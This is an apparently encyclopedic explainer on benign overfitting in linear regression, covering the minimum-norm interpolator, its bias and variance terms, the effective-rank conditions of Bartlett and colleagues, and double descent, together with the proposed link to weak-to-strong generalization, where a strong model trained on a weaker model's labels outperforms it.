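# Benign overfitting in linear regression and its proposed link to weak-to-strong learning

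## Exact fits to noisy data and learning from a weaker teacher

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every label in its training data exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases almost as well as any model could. Statisticians have worked out in detail when this happens in linear regression. Weak-to-strong generalization, an idea from AI safety research, occurs when a strong model learns a task only from a weaker model's answers and ends up better at the task than the weaker model. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that benign overfitting helps explain weak-to-strong generalization, because a strong model that fits the weaker model's mistakes exactly resembles a regression that fits noise exactly.

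### Linear prediction and label noise

A linear model predicts a number y from d features by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. With the features in a vector x and the coefficients in a vector θ, the prediction is xᵀθ. The features might be the pixels of an image or the internal activations of a neural network, so d can be very large.

The standard set-up assumes that labels follow y = xᵀθ* + ξ, where θ* is the vector of best possible coefficients and ξ is label noise, the part of the label that nobody could predict from the features x, such as a measurement error or a labelling mistake. The learner has to estimate θ* from n labelled examples.

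Training error is the average squared gap between predictions and labels on those n examples. In use, what matters is the error on new examples from the same source. Even θ* has some error there, since new labels carry noise too, so theorists subtract it. The remainder is the excess risk:

excess risk of θ = E[(y − xᵀθ)²] − E[(y − xᵀθ*)²] = E[(xᵀ(θ − θ*))²],

where E is the average over new examples. An excess risk of zero means that the model predicts as well as θ*.

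An error in the coefficients adds more to the excess risk when it lies along a direction in which the data vary more. For features with mean zero, the covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] describes how each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the data along direction i. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. In images, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together, so a few directions account for most of the variance and many others account for little. If δ_i is the error in θ along direction i, the excess risk is the sum of λ_i δ_i² over all directions. For example, an error of 0.5 adds 1 to the excess risk along a direction with variance 4, but only 0.0025 along a direction with variance 0.01.

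### Why an exact fit looked like a failure

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the noise. For most of their field's history, statisticians treated it as a warning sign. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) cites a popular textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, for the view that a model with no training error has overfitted and will usually do badly on new cases. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes another passage from the same book, which describes interpolating fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

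A model with zero training error has fitted its coefficients to the noise in its sample, and the next sample will have different noise. Learning theorists formalized this concern by proving that the gap between true error and training error is at most of order √(capacity/n), where capacity measures how rich a set of functions the learner can choose from. Low training error therefore guarantees low error on new data when capacity is small compared with n, but the bound gives no guarantee when capacity is comparable to n. The practical advice was to enlarge the model until the gain in fit no longer outweighed the weaker guarantee, which happens at the bottom of a U-shaped curve of error against model size. A model large enough to interpolate noise is far to the right of that minimum, where the curve predicts high error.

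The nearest-neighbour rule, an old method, gives each new case the label of the closest training example, so it fits its training data exactly. Even so, as the sample grows, its error rate approaches a limit that is at most twice the lowest possible rate. Belkin suggests that statisticians dismissed the method as an aberration.

### Networks and kernel machines that fit corrupted labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the question pressing. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and no explicit safeguards against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% in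 training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that these networks can fit nearly anything, so a capacity bound cannot account for why they predict well when the labels are real. If they could express only simple functions, their training error would have to be close to their true error. Random labels force a high true error, so the training error would have been high too, but it was not.

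Between these extremes, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels. At every level of corruption, the networks fitted the training set perfectly. Test error rose steadily with the corruption, reaching 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only as the corrupted fraction approached 100%. The networks had memorized the wrong labels but still learned enough from the correct ones to predict reasonably well. However, later experiments in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) found that deep networks trained to interpolate noisy labels settle at an error above the lowest possible.

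Models without many layers can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, ran similar tests on kernel machines. A kernel machine is a linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features that a fixed formula computes from the inputs. On artificial data with two well-separated classes and 1% label noise, the exact fits misclassified about 1% of new cases, the lowest error rate possible. With 10% noise, their error rate was slightly above the lowest possible. Even with 80% of labels corrupted, they predicted well above chance. On the paper's real data sets, stopping the training early brought little or no benefit.

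For numbers like these, a classical bound on the gap between training and test error would have to be very tight to be useful. Suppose a fraction q of the labels in a two-class problem is random. Then every predictor gets at least q/2 of new labels wrong, while guessing gets half wrong. Since training error is zero, Belkin argues, a useful bound on the gap would have to lie between q/2 and 1/2. At q = 0.8 that is between 0.4 and 0.5, and nobody knows a general bound that tight. Exact fits do surprisingly well, but Belkin adds that they are not necessary for good prediction, and that in some models a little regularization is provably better.

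### The minimum-norm interpolator

Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression because it is the simplest setting for the question. If the rows of a matrix X are the n training inputs and the vector y holds their labels, a coefficient vector θ interpolates the data, meaning it has zero training error, when Xθ = y. When there are more features than examples (d > n) and the examples are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors satisfy this equation. Many of them predict terribly, so any result about interpolation has to specify which one the learner ends up with.

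The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution of smallest Euclidean length. Its formula takes three steps:

1. Split any solution θ into a part built from the training inputs, Xᵀα for some vector α, and a part perpendicular to all of them.
2. The perpendicular part changes no training prediction and only adds length, so the shortest solution has none. Hence θ = Xᵀα.
3. Substituting into Xθ = y gives XXᵀα = y, so α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

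The result is θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution when θ starts at zero, even without a penalty on the length of θ. Each step adds multiples of training inputs to θ, so θ remains a combination of training inputs, and Zhang and colleagues show that only one such combination interpolates. Starting elsewhere can lead to a different solution because training never changes the component of θ perpendicular to the data, as Belkin and colleagues note.

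Suppose the training data is one example with two features, x = (2, 1), and label y = 5. The weight vectors (0, 5), (3, −1) and (2, 1) all fit it exactly, since each has a dot product of 5 with x. The formula gives (2, 1), the shortest vector that fits. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction of x and converges to the same vector. If it starts at (1, −2), which is perpendicular to x, it converges to (3, −1).

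In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) give the standard definition, under which overfitting is benign if the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator of noisy labels goes to zero as the sample grows. They also point out that other optimizers, such as Adam, can favour solutions that are small in a different norm.

A small norm alone does not guarantee good predictions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The choice of features and the spread of their variance evidently matter too. Bartlett and colleagues turned that observation into a theorem with conditions on effective ranks, which are a way of counting the low-variance directions.

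### The weak-to-strong experiment

The other half of the subject began at OpenAI. Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgments of their output, which works when people can tell good output from bad. For systems much more capable than people, human labels would often be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem by analogy, with a small model in the place of the human. For each task they trained three models:

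- The teacher is a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned on true labels. It then labelled examples it had not seen. These labels, right or wrong, are the pseudo-labels.
- The student is a large pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the pseudo-labels alone.
- The ceiling is the same large model, fine-tuned on true labels. It stands for what the large model can do with good supervision.

They scored all three against the true labels, and summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

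PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Theoretical work usually measures error instead of accuracy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write the same ratio as (L_T − L_S)/(L_T − L_C), where L_T, L_S and L_C are the errors of the teacher, student and ceiling. Since L_C cannot be negative, a student that beats its teacher has a PGR of at least (L_T − L_S)/L_T, a lower bound that theorists can calculate without knowing the ceiling.

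The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With plain fine-tuning, students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification data sets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
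| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling (predict which reply people prefer) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little recovery at any size |

Changing the training helped in some cases. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

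These results date from 2023, and methods have since improved. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Applying one of the agents' methods to a production model gained half a point, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues considered within the noise in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Many of the agents' methods filter, reweight or correct the pseudo-labels before the student trains on them, so they are poor evidence on why plain fine-tuning works, which benign overfitting might explain.

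### A student able to copy every error

Burns and colleagues' informal explanation was that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the pseudo-labels only have to elicit what it has learned. They also saw a limit to the analogy with human supervision. Today's large models may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes, while future ones will probably represent human behaviour very well and could easily copy human errors, which the training rewards. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) notes that the student is explicitly trained to fit the teacher's labels, yet does not merely imitate them.

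A student may outperform its teacher because something keeps it from fitting the teacher's errors, such as limited capacity, a penalty on large coefficients, or early stopping. In the model that Medvedev and colleagues study, with unlimited pseudo-labels, early stopping is necessary because a student trained to convergence has exactly the teacher's error. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) prove that the student's error can go to zero even when the student can represent the teacher perfectly and fits every pseudo-label, and the teacher is barely better than chance.

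That is possible because the student can agree with the teacher on all m training inputs and still disagree on others. In the earlier example, suppose the teacher's coefficients are (3, −1). It labels the input (2, 1) with a 5, and the minimum-norm student learns the coefficients (2, 1) from that label. The student fits its whole training set exactly, but on the new input (0, 1) the teacher predicts −1 and the student predicts 1. If the true coefficients are (2, 1), the student has none of the teacher's error, but if they are (3, −1), the teacher's prediction is correct and the student's is wrong.

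Results on benign overfitting do not automatically apply to learning from a weaker teacher. They mostly concern noise that is independent across examples, whereas a teacher's errors depend on the input, so similar inputs tend to get similar wrong answers. A student can learn these errors as a pattern, and Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

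## How a linear model can fit noise and still predict well

An error in a coefficient adds to the prediction error in proportion to the variance of the data in that coefficient's direction. A linear model can therefore fit noise and still predict well if it does so with the coefficients of directions in which the data barely vary. When there are many more such directions than training examples, the minimum-norm interpolator fits most of the noise with those coefficients.

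### Splitting the error into signal and noise

Let the vector ξ hold the noise in the n training labels, so that y = Xθ* + ξ. Substituting this into θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y and subtracting θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* = −(I − P)θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ, where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the training inputs and removes the rest. So (I − P)θ* is the part of the true coefficient vector perpendicular to every training input. The minimum-norm rule sets this part to zero even when the labels have no noise. The second term, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ, is the coefficient vector the model would learn if the labels were pure noise.

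The excess risk is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*). Multiplying this out produces a signal term, a noise term and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero whatever the inputs are. If the noise has variance σ², the result in the notation of Bartlett and colleagues is

average excess risk = θ*ᵀBθ* + σ² tr(C), with

B = (I − P)Σ(I − P) and C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹,

where tr(C) is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. This is an average over possible noise, but they also bound the risk for a single draw. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most 2θ*ᵀBθ* + cσ² log(1/δ) tr(C) for some constant c.

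Statisticians call the two terms bias and variance. The bias does not depend on the noise and the variance does not depend on θ*, so each can be small or large regardless of the other. Dropping the cross term is valid only when the noise is unrelated to the inputs. A weak teacher's errors are related to the inputs, so a proof about pseudo-labels needs a different argument for this step.

### Many small directions act as a ridge penalty

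Take the k directions of largest variance and call the remaining ones the tail. Let X₁ be the part of the training data along the first k directions and X₂ the part along the tail. Then

XXᵀ = X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ.

The entries of X₂X₂ᵀ are dot products between the tails of training inputs. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's tail, which averages γ = Σ_{i>k} λ_i, the sum of the tail eigenvalues. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs' tails. If the features are independent, it averages zero and has a typical size of √(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²). When the tail has very many directions of similar variance, the diagonal entries are far larger than the off-diagonal ones, and X₂X₂ᵀ is close to γI, a multiple of the identity matrix.

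This has a large effect on the first k coefficients, which follows in three steps:

1. Choose any values θ₁ for the first k coefficients. They leave a part e = y − X₁θ₁ of the labels unexplained, and the tail coefficients have to fit e exactly.
2. By the minimum-norm formula, the shortest tail coefficients that do so have squared length eᵀ(X₂X₂ᵀ)⁻¹e, which is about ‖e‖²/γ.
3. The minimum-norm rule therefore picks the θ₁ that minimizes ‖θ₁‖² + ‖e‖²/γ. Multiplying by γ does not change the minimizer, so it is the same to minimize ‖y − X₁θ₁‖² + γ‖θ₁‖².

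The last expression is the objective of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients to the squared training error. The first k coefficients of the interpolator are therefore close to those from ridge regression on only the first k features, with a penalty of γ. The fitting procedure does not explicitly include this penalty, and the full model still has zero training error.

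Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning* (2021), call the effect self-induced regularization. They distinguish it from gradient descent's tendency to find short solutions because it also depends on the data having a suitable tail. Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, base their whole proof on the same decomposition into a ridge estimator and an "overfitting component". Any explicit ridge penalty adds to γ.

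The approximation X₂X₂ᵀ ≈ γI can fail. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all eigenvalues of X₂X₂ᵀ lie between γ/c − cnλ_{k+1} and c(γ + nλ_{k+1}) for some constant c. The eigenvalues are therefore within a constant factor of each other if γ is large enough compared with nλ_{k+1}. In the general theorem, this condition is stated in terms of an effective rank.

### Why the stored noise rarely reaches new predictions

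On a training input, the tail coefficients have to supply the whole unexplained part of the label, noise included. They can do this because the input's own tail has squared length γ. A new input's tail has a dot product of only about √(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²) with the tail of any training input. The noise in one training label therefore enters a new prediction multiplied by roughly √(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²)/γ. There are n such contributions with random signs, so their variances add up:

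noise error from the tail ≈ σ² · n Σ_{i>k} λ_i² / (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)².

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, describe this geometrically: a new data point is almost orthogonal to all the old ones, so fitting the noise in the old points hardly affects the prediction for the new one.

Noise also disturbs the first k coefficients, as it would in any regression. Ordinary least squares with k features projects the n noise values onto a k-dimensional space. The projected noise has a total squared size of about σ²k, so the average squared error over the n examples is about σ²k/n. The ridge effect reduces this error slightly.

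### A worked example

Suppose we have n = 100 training examples and label noise with variance 1. One input direction has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Another 10,000 directions each have variance 0.001 and a true coefficient of zero. The signal and the noise then have the same variance, and a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

The tail sum is γ = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The dot product between the tails of two different inputs is typically √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, a hundredth of the diagonal entries. Each row has 99 of these small entries, and together they still matter a little: random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues of X₂X₂ᵀ between about 8.1 and 12.1. Treating them all as 10 is a reasonable approximation, and the rest is arithmetic:

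- **Main coefficient.** The 100 training values of the main feature have squares that sum to about 100. Ridge regression with a penalty of 10 divides by 110 where least squares would divide by 100, so without noise the coefficient would be 100/110, or 0.909.
- **Signal error.** The coefficient is too small by 0.091 along a direction with variance 1. This adds 0.091² ≈ 0.008.
- **Noise in the main coefficient.** Multiplying each noise value by its feature value and summing gives a number with variance 100. After division by 110, the variance is 100/110² ≈ 0.008.
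- **Noise in the tail.** Each label's noise enters a new prediction multiplied by about 0.1/10 = 0.01. For 100 labels, the variance is 100 × 0.01² = 0.010.

The excess risk is therefore about 0.027, even though the model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly. Least squares on the main feature alone would have an excess risk of about 0.010, but it requires knowing in advance that only this feature matters.

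The more precise theory in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) gives nearly the same numbers. In the present notation, τ is the solution of n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + τ), and the interpolator keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + τ) of the coefficient along direction i. Here τ is 0.0999, so the main coefficient shrinks to 0.909, as before. The paper's formula for the full excess risk gives 0.027.

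Now keep the tail sum at 10, but spread it over only 200 directions of variance 0.05.

| | 10,000 directions of variance 0.001 | 200 directions of variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail sum γ | 10 | 10 |
| Typical dot product between two tails | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Eigenvalues of X₂X₂ᵀ | 8.1 to 12.1 | 0.9 to 29 |
| Main coefficient without noise | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Noise error | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| Excess risk | 0.027 | 1.0 |

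The main coefficient is slightly more accurate than before, but the model now predicts no better than one that always predicts zero. Almost all of the error comes from noise in the tail. The approximate formula for that noise gives 100 × 0.5/10² = 0.5, which is only half the true value, because it uses 10 for every eigenvalue of X₂X₂ᵀ. Fitting the labels involves dividing by these eigenvalues, so noise along a direction with an eigenvalue near 0.9 produces very large coefficients.

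### The error peak when d is close to n

There is an exact formula for a tail with equal eigenvalues. If all d features have variance λ, then Σ = λI and C simplifies to λ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of XXᵀ are proportional to λ, so λ cancels and only the number of features matters. For Gaussian features, *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the average of tr(C) as n/(d − n − 1) when d is at least n + 2. With n = 100, that is 100/99 ≈ 1.01 for d = 200 and 100/9,899 ≈ 0.010 for d = 10,000, consistent with the two examples.

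The formula has a geometric explanation. To fit the noise in one label without changing the fit to the others, the model has to adjust its coefficients along the part of that label's input that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs. Those inputs span n − 1 of the d dimensions, so for features of variance 1 the squared length of the perpendicular part averages d − n + 1. When d is barely larger than n, this part is very short, and moving the prediction by the required amount takes very large coefficients along it. The noise term is the sum of the reciprocals of these squared lengths, one for each of the n inputs, and each reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1).

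With fewer features than examples, the model cannot interpolate, and ordinary least squares averages out some of the noise. Leo Breiman and David Freedman worked out this case in 1983. The noise term is d/(n − d − 1) for d up to n − 2, and it also grows without limit as d approaches n. The table shows both sides of the peak for 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and features of equal variance. The last column gives the part of the squared length of θ* that is perpendicular to the training inputs, which the model cannot learn.

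| Number of features d | Noise error | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | none |
| 90 | 10 | none |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | at most 1% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 99% |

The infinite values are averages over possible training sets. Any one training set gives a finite error, but sets with a nearly degenerate XXᵀ are common enough to make the average diverge. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) likewise attributes the location of the peak to the smallest singular value of the data matrix, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ when d exceeds n.

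Past the peak, extra features reduce the noise error because the model can spread the same fit over more coefficients, which makes the shortest solution shorter, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). For equal-variance features, which need not be Gaussian, they prove that both the noise error and the length of the solution diverge at d = n and fall beyond it. The peak depends on the coefficients becoming large, so it need not occur at d = n. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) covers models in which it occurs with fewer features than examples. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

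Belkin, Hsu and two co-authors named the full curve double descent, because error falls, rises to a peak near d = n and falls again. The peak was already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it through earlier theory and through experiments with linear classifiers on real data.

Test error can peak even without label noise. If the model uses only some of the relevant features, the effect of the omitted ones acts like noise. In the Gaussian model of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the squared coefficients of the omitted features add to σ² in the noise term. They also find an infinite error around d = n in a model based on Fourier series that has no label noise.

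### Where the second descent leads

A second descent does not imply benign overfitting. In the table, the noise error becomes negligible at 10,000 features, but the model also loses 99% of the signal, so its error approaches that of always predicting zero. The implicit penalty causes this loss. With 10,000 directions of variance 1, the tail sum is about 10,000, while the training data contribute only about 100 along any single direction, so the model keeps about 1% of each coefficient.

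Hastie and colleagues calculate how the interpolator's error depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖θ*‖²/σ², for features of variance 1. If the ratio is at most 1, then for every d above n the interpolator has higher error than predicting zero. If the ratio is 5, the interpolator has lower error than predicting zero once d exceeds 1.25n. It does best in this range at about d = 1.8n, after which its error rises again. Even then, the error is lowest overall at some d below n.

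Tsigler and Bartlett show how a model that fits noise can either lose the signal or keep it. They fit 60 noisy samples of cos(3x), with noise of standard deviation 0.4, using the functions cos(mx) as features. The fit is good with the first three features, but noise badly distorts it with 50. With 2,000 equally weighted features, the fitted curve passes through every point but stays near zero everywhere else. If each feature is divided by m, fast oscillations have less variance than slow ones. The curve then still passes through every point but follows cos(3x) between them, because the slow features fit the signal and the fast ones fit the noise.

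Whether more features help also depends on what the modeller knows about them. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider a case with 40 examples and 100 relevant features, where the squared coefficients sum to 1 and the noise has variance 0.04. If the modeller adds features in random order, the average squared error on new labels is 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest for any number of features. If the modeller can add the most important features first, and the squared coefficients fall as 1/j², the error is about 0.12 with only 14 features, so using all 100 is a poor choice even though that is well past the peak in error.

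Hastie and colleagues find a more favourable case, in which a few hidden variables determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. For natural choices of the parameters, the error then keeps falling after the peak and is lowest when d is largest relative to n. The hidden variables produce a few directions of large variance that contain the signal. Each additional feature makes those directions stand out more and adds another direction of small variance over which the model can spread the noise.

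## The effective-rank conditions for benign overfitting

Directions of small variance can absorb label noise if there are enough of them, their variances are similar, and their total variance is not too large. Bartlett and colleagues made these requirements precise in a theorem for any covariance matrix and sample size. The theorem bounds the noise error above and below by the same expression, up to constant factors, so the condition on noise is both necessary and sufficient.

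### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns the minimum-norm interpolator of n labelled examples, under five assumptions:

1. Features and labels have mean zero.
2. Along the eigenvectors of Σ, the features are independent of each other. Each is also subgaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution or rarer. The constant σ_x sets the scale of this comparison after each feature is divided by its standard deviation.
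3. The label noise has variance at least σ² at every input.
4. At every input, the noise averages zero and is subgaussian with scale σ_y. The true relation between features and labels is therefore exactly linear.
5. The n training inputs remain linearly independent even without their components along any one eigenvector, so an exact fit always exists.

Gaussian features and labels with mean zero satisfy all five if more than n eigenvalues are positive. The number of features may be infinite as long as the eigenvalues have a finite sum.

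The second assumption is restrictive because it requires features along the eigenvectors to be independent. These features are always uncorrelated, but independence is much stronger. Kernel machines with infinitely many features usually violate this assumption, and Bartlett and colleagues list them among the important cases their theorem excludes. Tsigler and Bartlett later proved the upper bound without assuming independence. A weak teacher's systematic errors violate the fourth assumption.

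### Two ways to count the tail

The theorem uses two effective ranks, both computed from the eigenvalues after the first k:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

r_k is the total variance of the tail divided by the tail's largest eigenvalue. If the tail consists of p equal eigenvalues, r_k and R_k both equal p. Unequal eigenvalues lower both, but r_k falls further because a single large eigenvalue is enough to reduce it. For example, a tail with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a sum of 8 and a sum of squares of 20, so r_k = 8/4 = 2 and R_k = 8²/20 = 3.2. In general, 1 ≤ r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

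In these terms, the earlier estimate of the noise error from the tail is σ²n/R_k, and the tail acts as a ridge penalty when r_k is large compared with n.

To decide where the tail begins, Bartlett and colleagues take the smallest k at which r_k reaches a fixed multiple of n:

k* = min{k ≥ 0 : r_k ≥ bn},

where b is a constant greater than 1. If no k qualifies, k* is infinite. *Deep learning* calls k* the effective dimension, since the model estimates about k* coefficients in the way that ordinary regression would.

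### The theorem

There are constants b, c and c₁, all greater than 1 and dependent only on σ_x, for which the following holds.

**If k* ≥ n/c₁**, the average excess risk is at least σ²/c.

**If k* < n/c₁**, then for any δ < 1 with log(1/δ) < n/c, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ c λ₁‖θ*‖² max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

and the average excess risk satisfies

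average excess risk ≥ (σ²/c) (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The upper bound has a signal term, which depends on θ*, and a noise term. Each of the three ratios in it has to be small for the interpolator to predict nearly as well as θ*:

- **r₀/n.** The total variance of the data, measured in units of the largest eigenvalue, must be small compared with n. Otherwise the implicit ridge penalty can shrink the true coefficients too much.
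- **k*/n.** Only a few directions, compared with n, may come before the tail, since each one adds about σ²/n to the error.
- **n/R_{k*}.** The tail must contain many more than n effective directions. By the definition of k*, R_{k*} is at least bn, so this ratio is never above 1/b. For benign overfitting it has to go to zero.

Bartlett and colleagues consider a sequence of covariance matrices, one for each sample size n and each with λ₁ = 1. They call the sequence benign if all three ratios go to zero as n grows. The number of effective directions is at most d, so d must grow faster than n. The tail eigenvalues have to be nearly equal if d is only moderately larger than n, but they can be quite uneven if d is much larger.

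The lower bound on the noise error holds for every θ*. The evidence that r₀/n must be small is weaker. For Gaussian data with noise variance λ₁‖θ*‖², Bartlett and colleagues prove that if r₀ exceeds a constant multiple of n log(1 + r₀), then for any given length there is a θ* of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times λ₁‖θ*‖², with probability at least 1/4. This leaves a logarithmic gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions. The result also covers only the worst θ*, and a more favourable one may be learnable at a larger r₀.

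The two conditions on noise are useful even without the condition on r₀. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares the interpolator with ridge regression at its best penalty. If R_k is large compared with n for some k that is small compared with n, the interpolator is nearly as good as the best ridge model, even if that model can't learn the target. In the earlier example with 10,000 features of equal variance, neither the interpolator nor any ridge model would recover the signal from 100 examples.

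Other proofs lead to similar conditions. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives sufficient conditions in terms of effective ranks by simultaneously bounding the error of all interpolators up to a given norm. Barzilai and Shamir similarly summarize the result by saying that a relatively low-dimensional part of the feature space contains most of the target and the rest has a large effective dimension.

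### The cost of noise in each direction

Most of the proof concerns tr(C), the factor that multiplies σ² in the average noise error. Bartlett and colleagues write it as a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ. Let z_i be the vector of the n training values of feature i, divided by the feature's standard deviation √λ_i. Then XXᵀ = Σ_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ and XΣXᵀ = Σ_i λ_i² z_i z_iᵀ. Substituting these into the definition of C gives

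tr(C) = Σ_i λ_i² z_iᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻² z_i.

Each term is the cost of fitting noise with the coefficient of one direction. The terms are hard to evaluate in this form because XXᵀ itself contains z_i. Let A_i be XXᵀ without the contribution of direction i. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, turns the cost of direction i into

λ_i² z_iᵀA_i⁻²z_i / (1 + λ_i z_iᵀA_i⁻¹z_i)².

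Since the features are independent, z_i is now independent of the matrix next to it and behaves like a random vector with squared length close to n.

The tail matrix is the part of XXᵀ that comes from directions after the first k. By the earlier bounds, if r_k ≥ bn, its eigenvalues all lie between γ/c and cγ with high probability, where γ is again the sum of the tail variances. Conversely, *Deep learning* notes that if the tail matrix is reliably this close to a multiple of the identity, then r_k must be at least a constant times n.

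Suppose for a moment that A_i is exactly γI. Then z_iᵀA_i⁻¹z_i is about n/γ and z_iᵀA_i⁻²z_i is about n/γ², so the cost of direction i is

(1/n) · (nλ_i / (γ + nλ_i))².

This has two simple limits:

- If λ_i is much larger than γ/n, the cost is about 1/n, the same as for a coefficient in ordinary least squares. It does not increase with λ_i. A coefficient error matters more along a direction of large variance, but the data also determine that coefficient more precisely.
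- If λ_i is much smaller than γ/n, the cost is about nλ_i²/γ². It falls with the square of the variance.

The definition of k* separates these cases correctly, up to the factor b. Since r_{k*} ≥ bn, the eigenvalue λ_{k*+1} is at most γ/(bn). Since k* is the smallest index that satisfies this condition, λ_{k*} is greater than γ/(bn). The contributions add up to k*/n for the large directions and n Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²/γ² = n/R_{k*} for the small ones.

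A_i also contains the other large directions, so it is not close to γI. There are at most k* of these directions, and they can raise at most k* of A_i's n eigenvalues far above γ. A random z_i has nearly all of its length in the remaining n − k* dimensions, where the eigenvalues are of order γ. The estimates above are therefore correct up to constant factors as long as k* is a small enough fraction of n.

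The signal error is θ*ᵀ(I − P)Σ(I − P)θ*. Since I − P removes everything in the span of the training inputs, subtracting the sample covariance XᵀX/n from Σ leaves the signal error unchanged. The signal error is therefore at most ‖θ*‖² times the largest error, over all directions, in estimating the variance from the sample covariance. A known result on covariance estimation bounds this estimation error by a constant times λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)}.

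### Why the noise condition is necessary

An upper bound on the excess risk shows only that certain spectra are sufficient for benign overfitting. To show that other spectra fail, Bartlett and colleagues need a lower bound on how much each direction adds to the excess risk, including when r_k is small and the tail matrix is far from a multiple of the identity.

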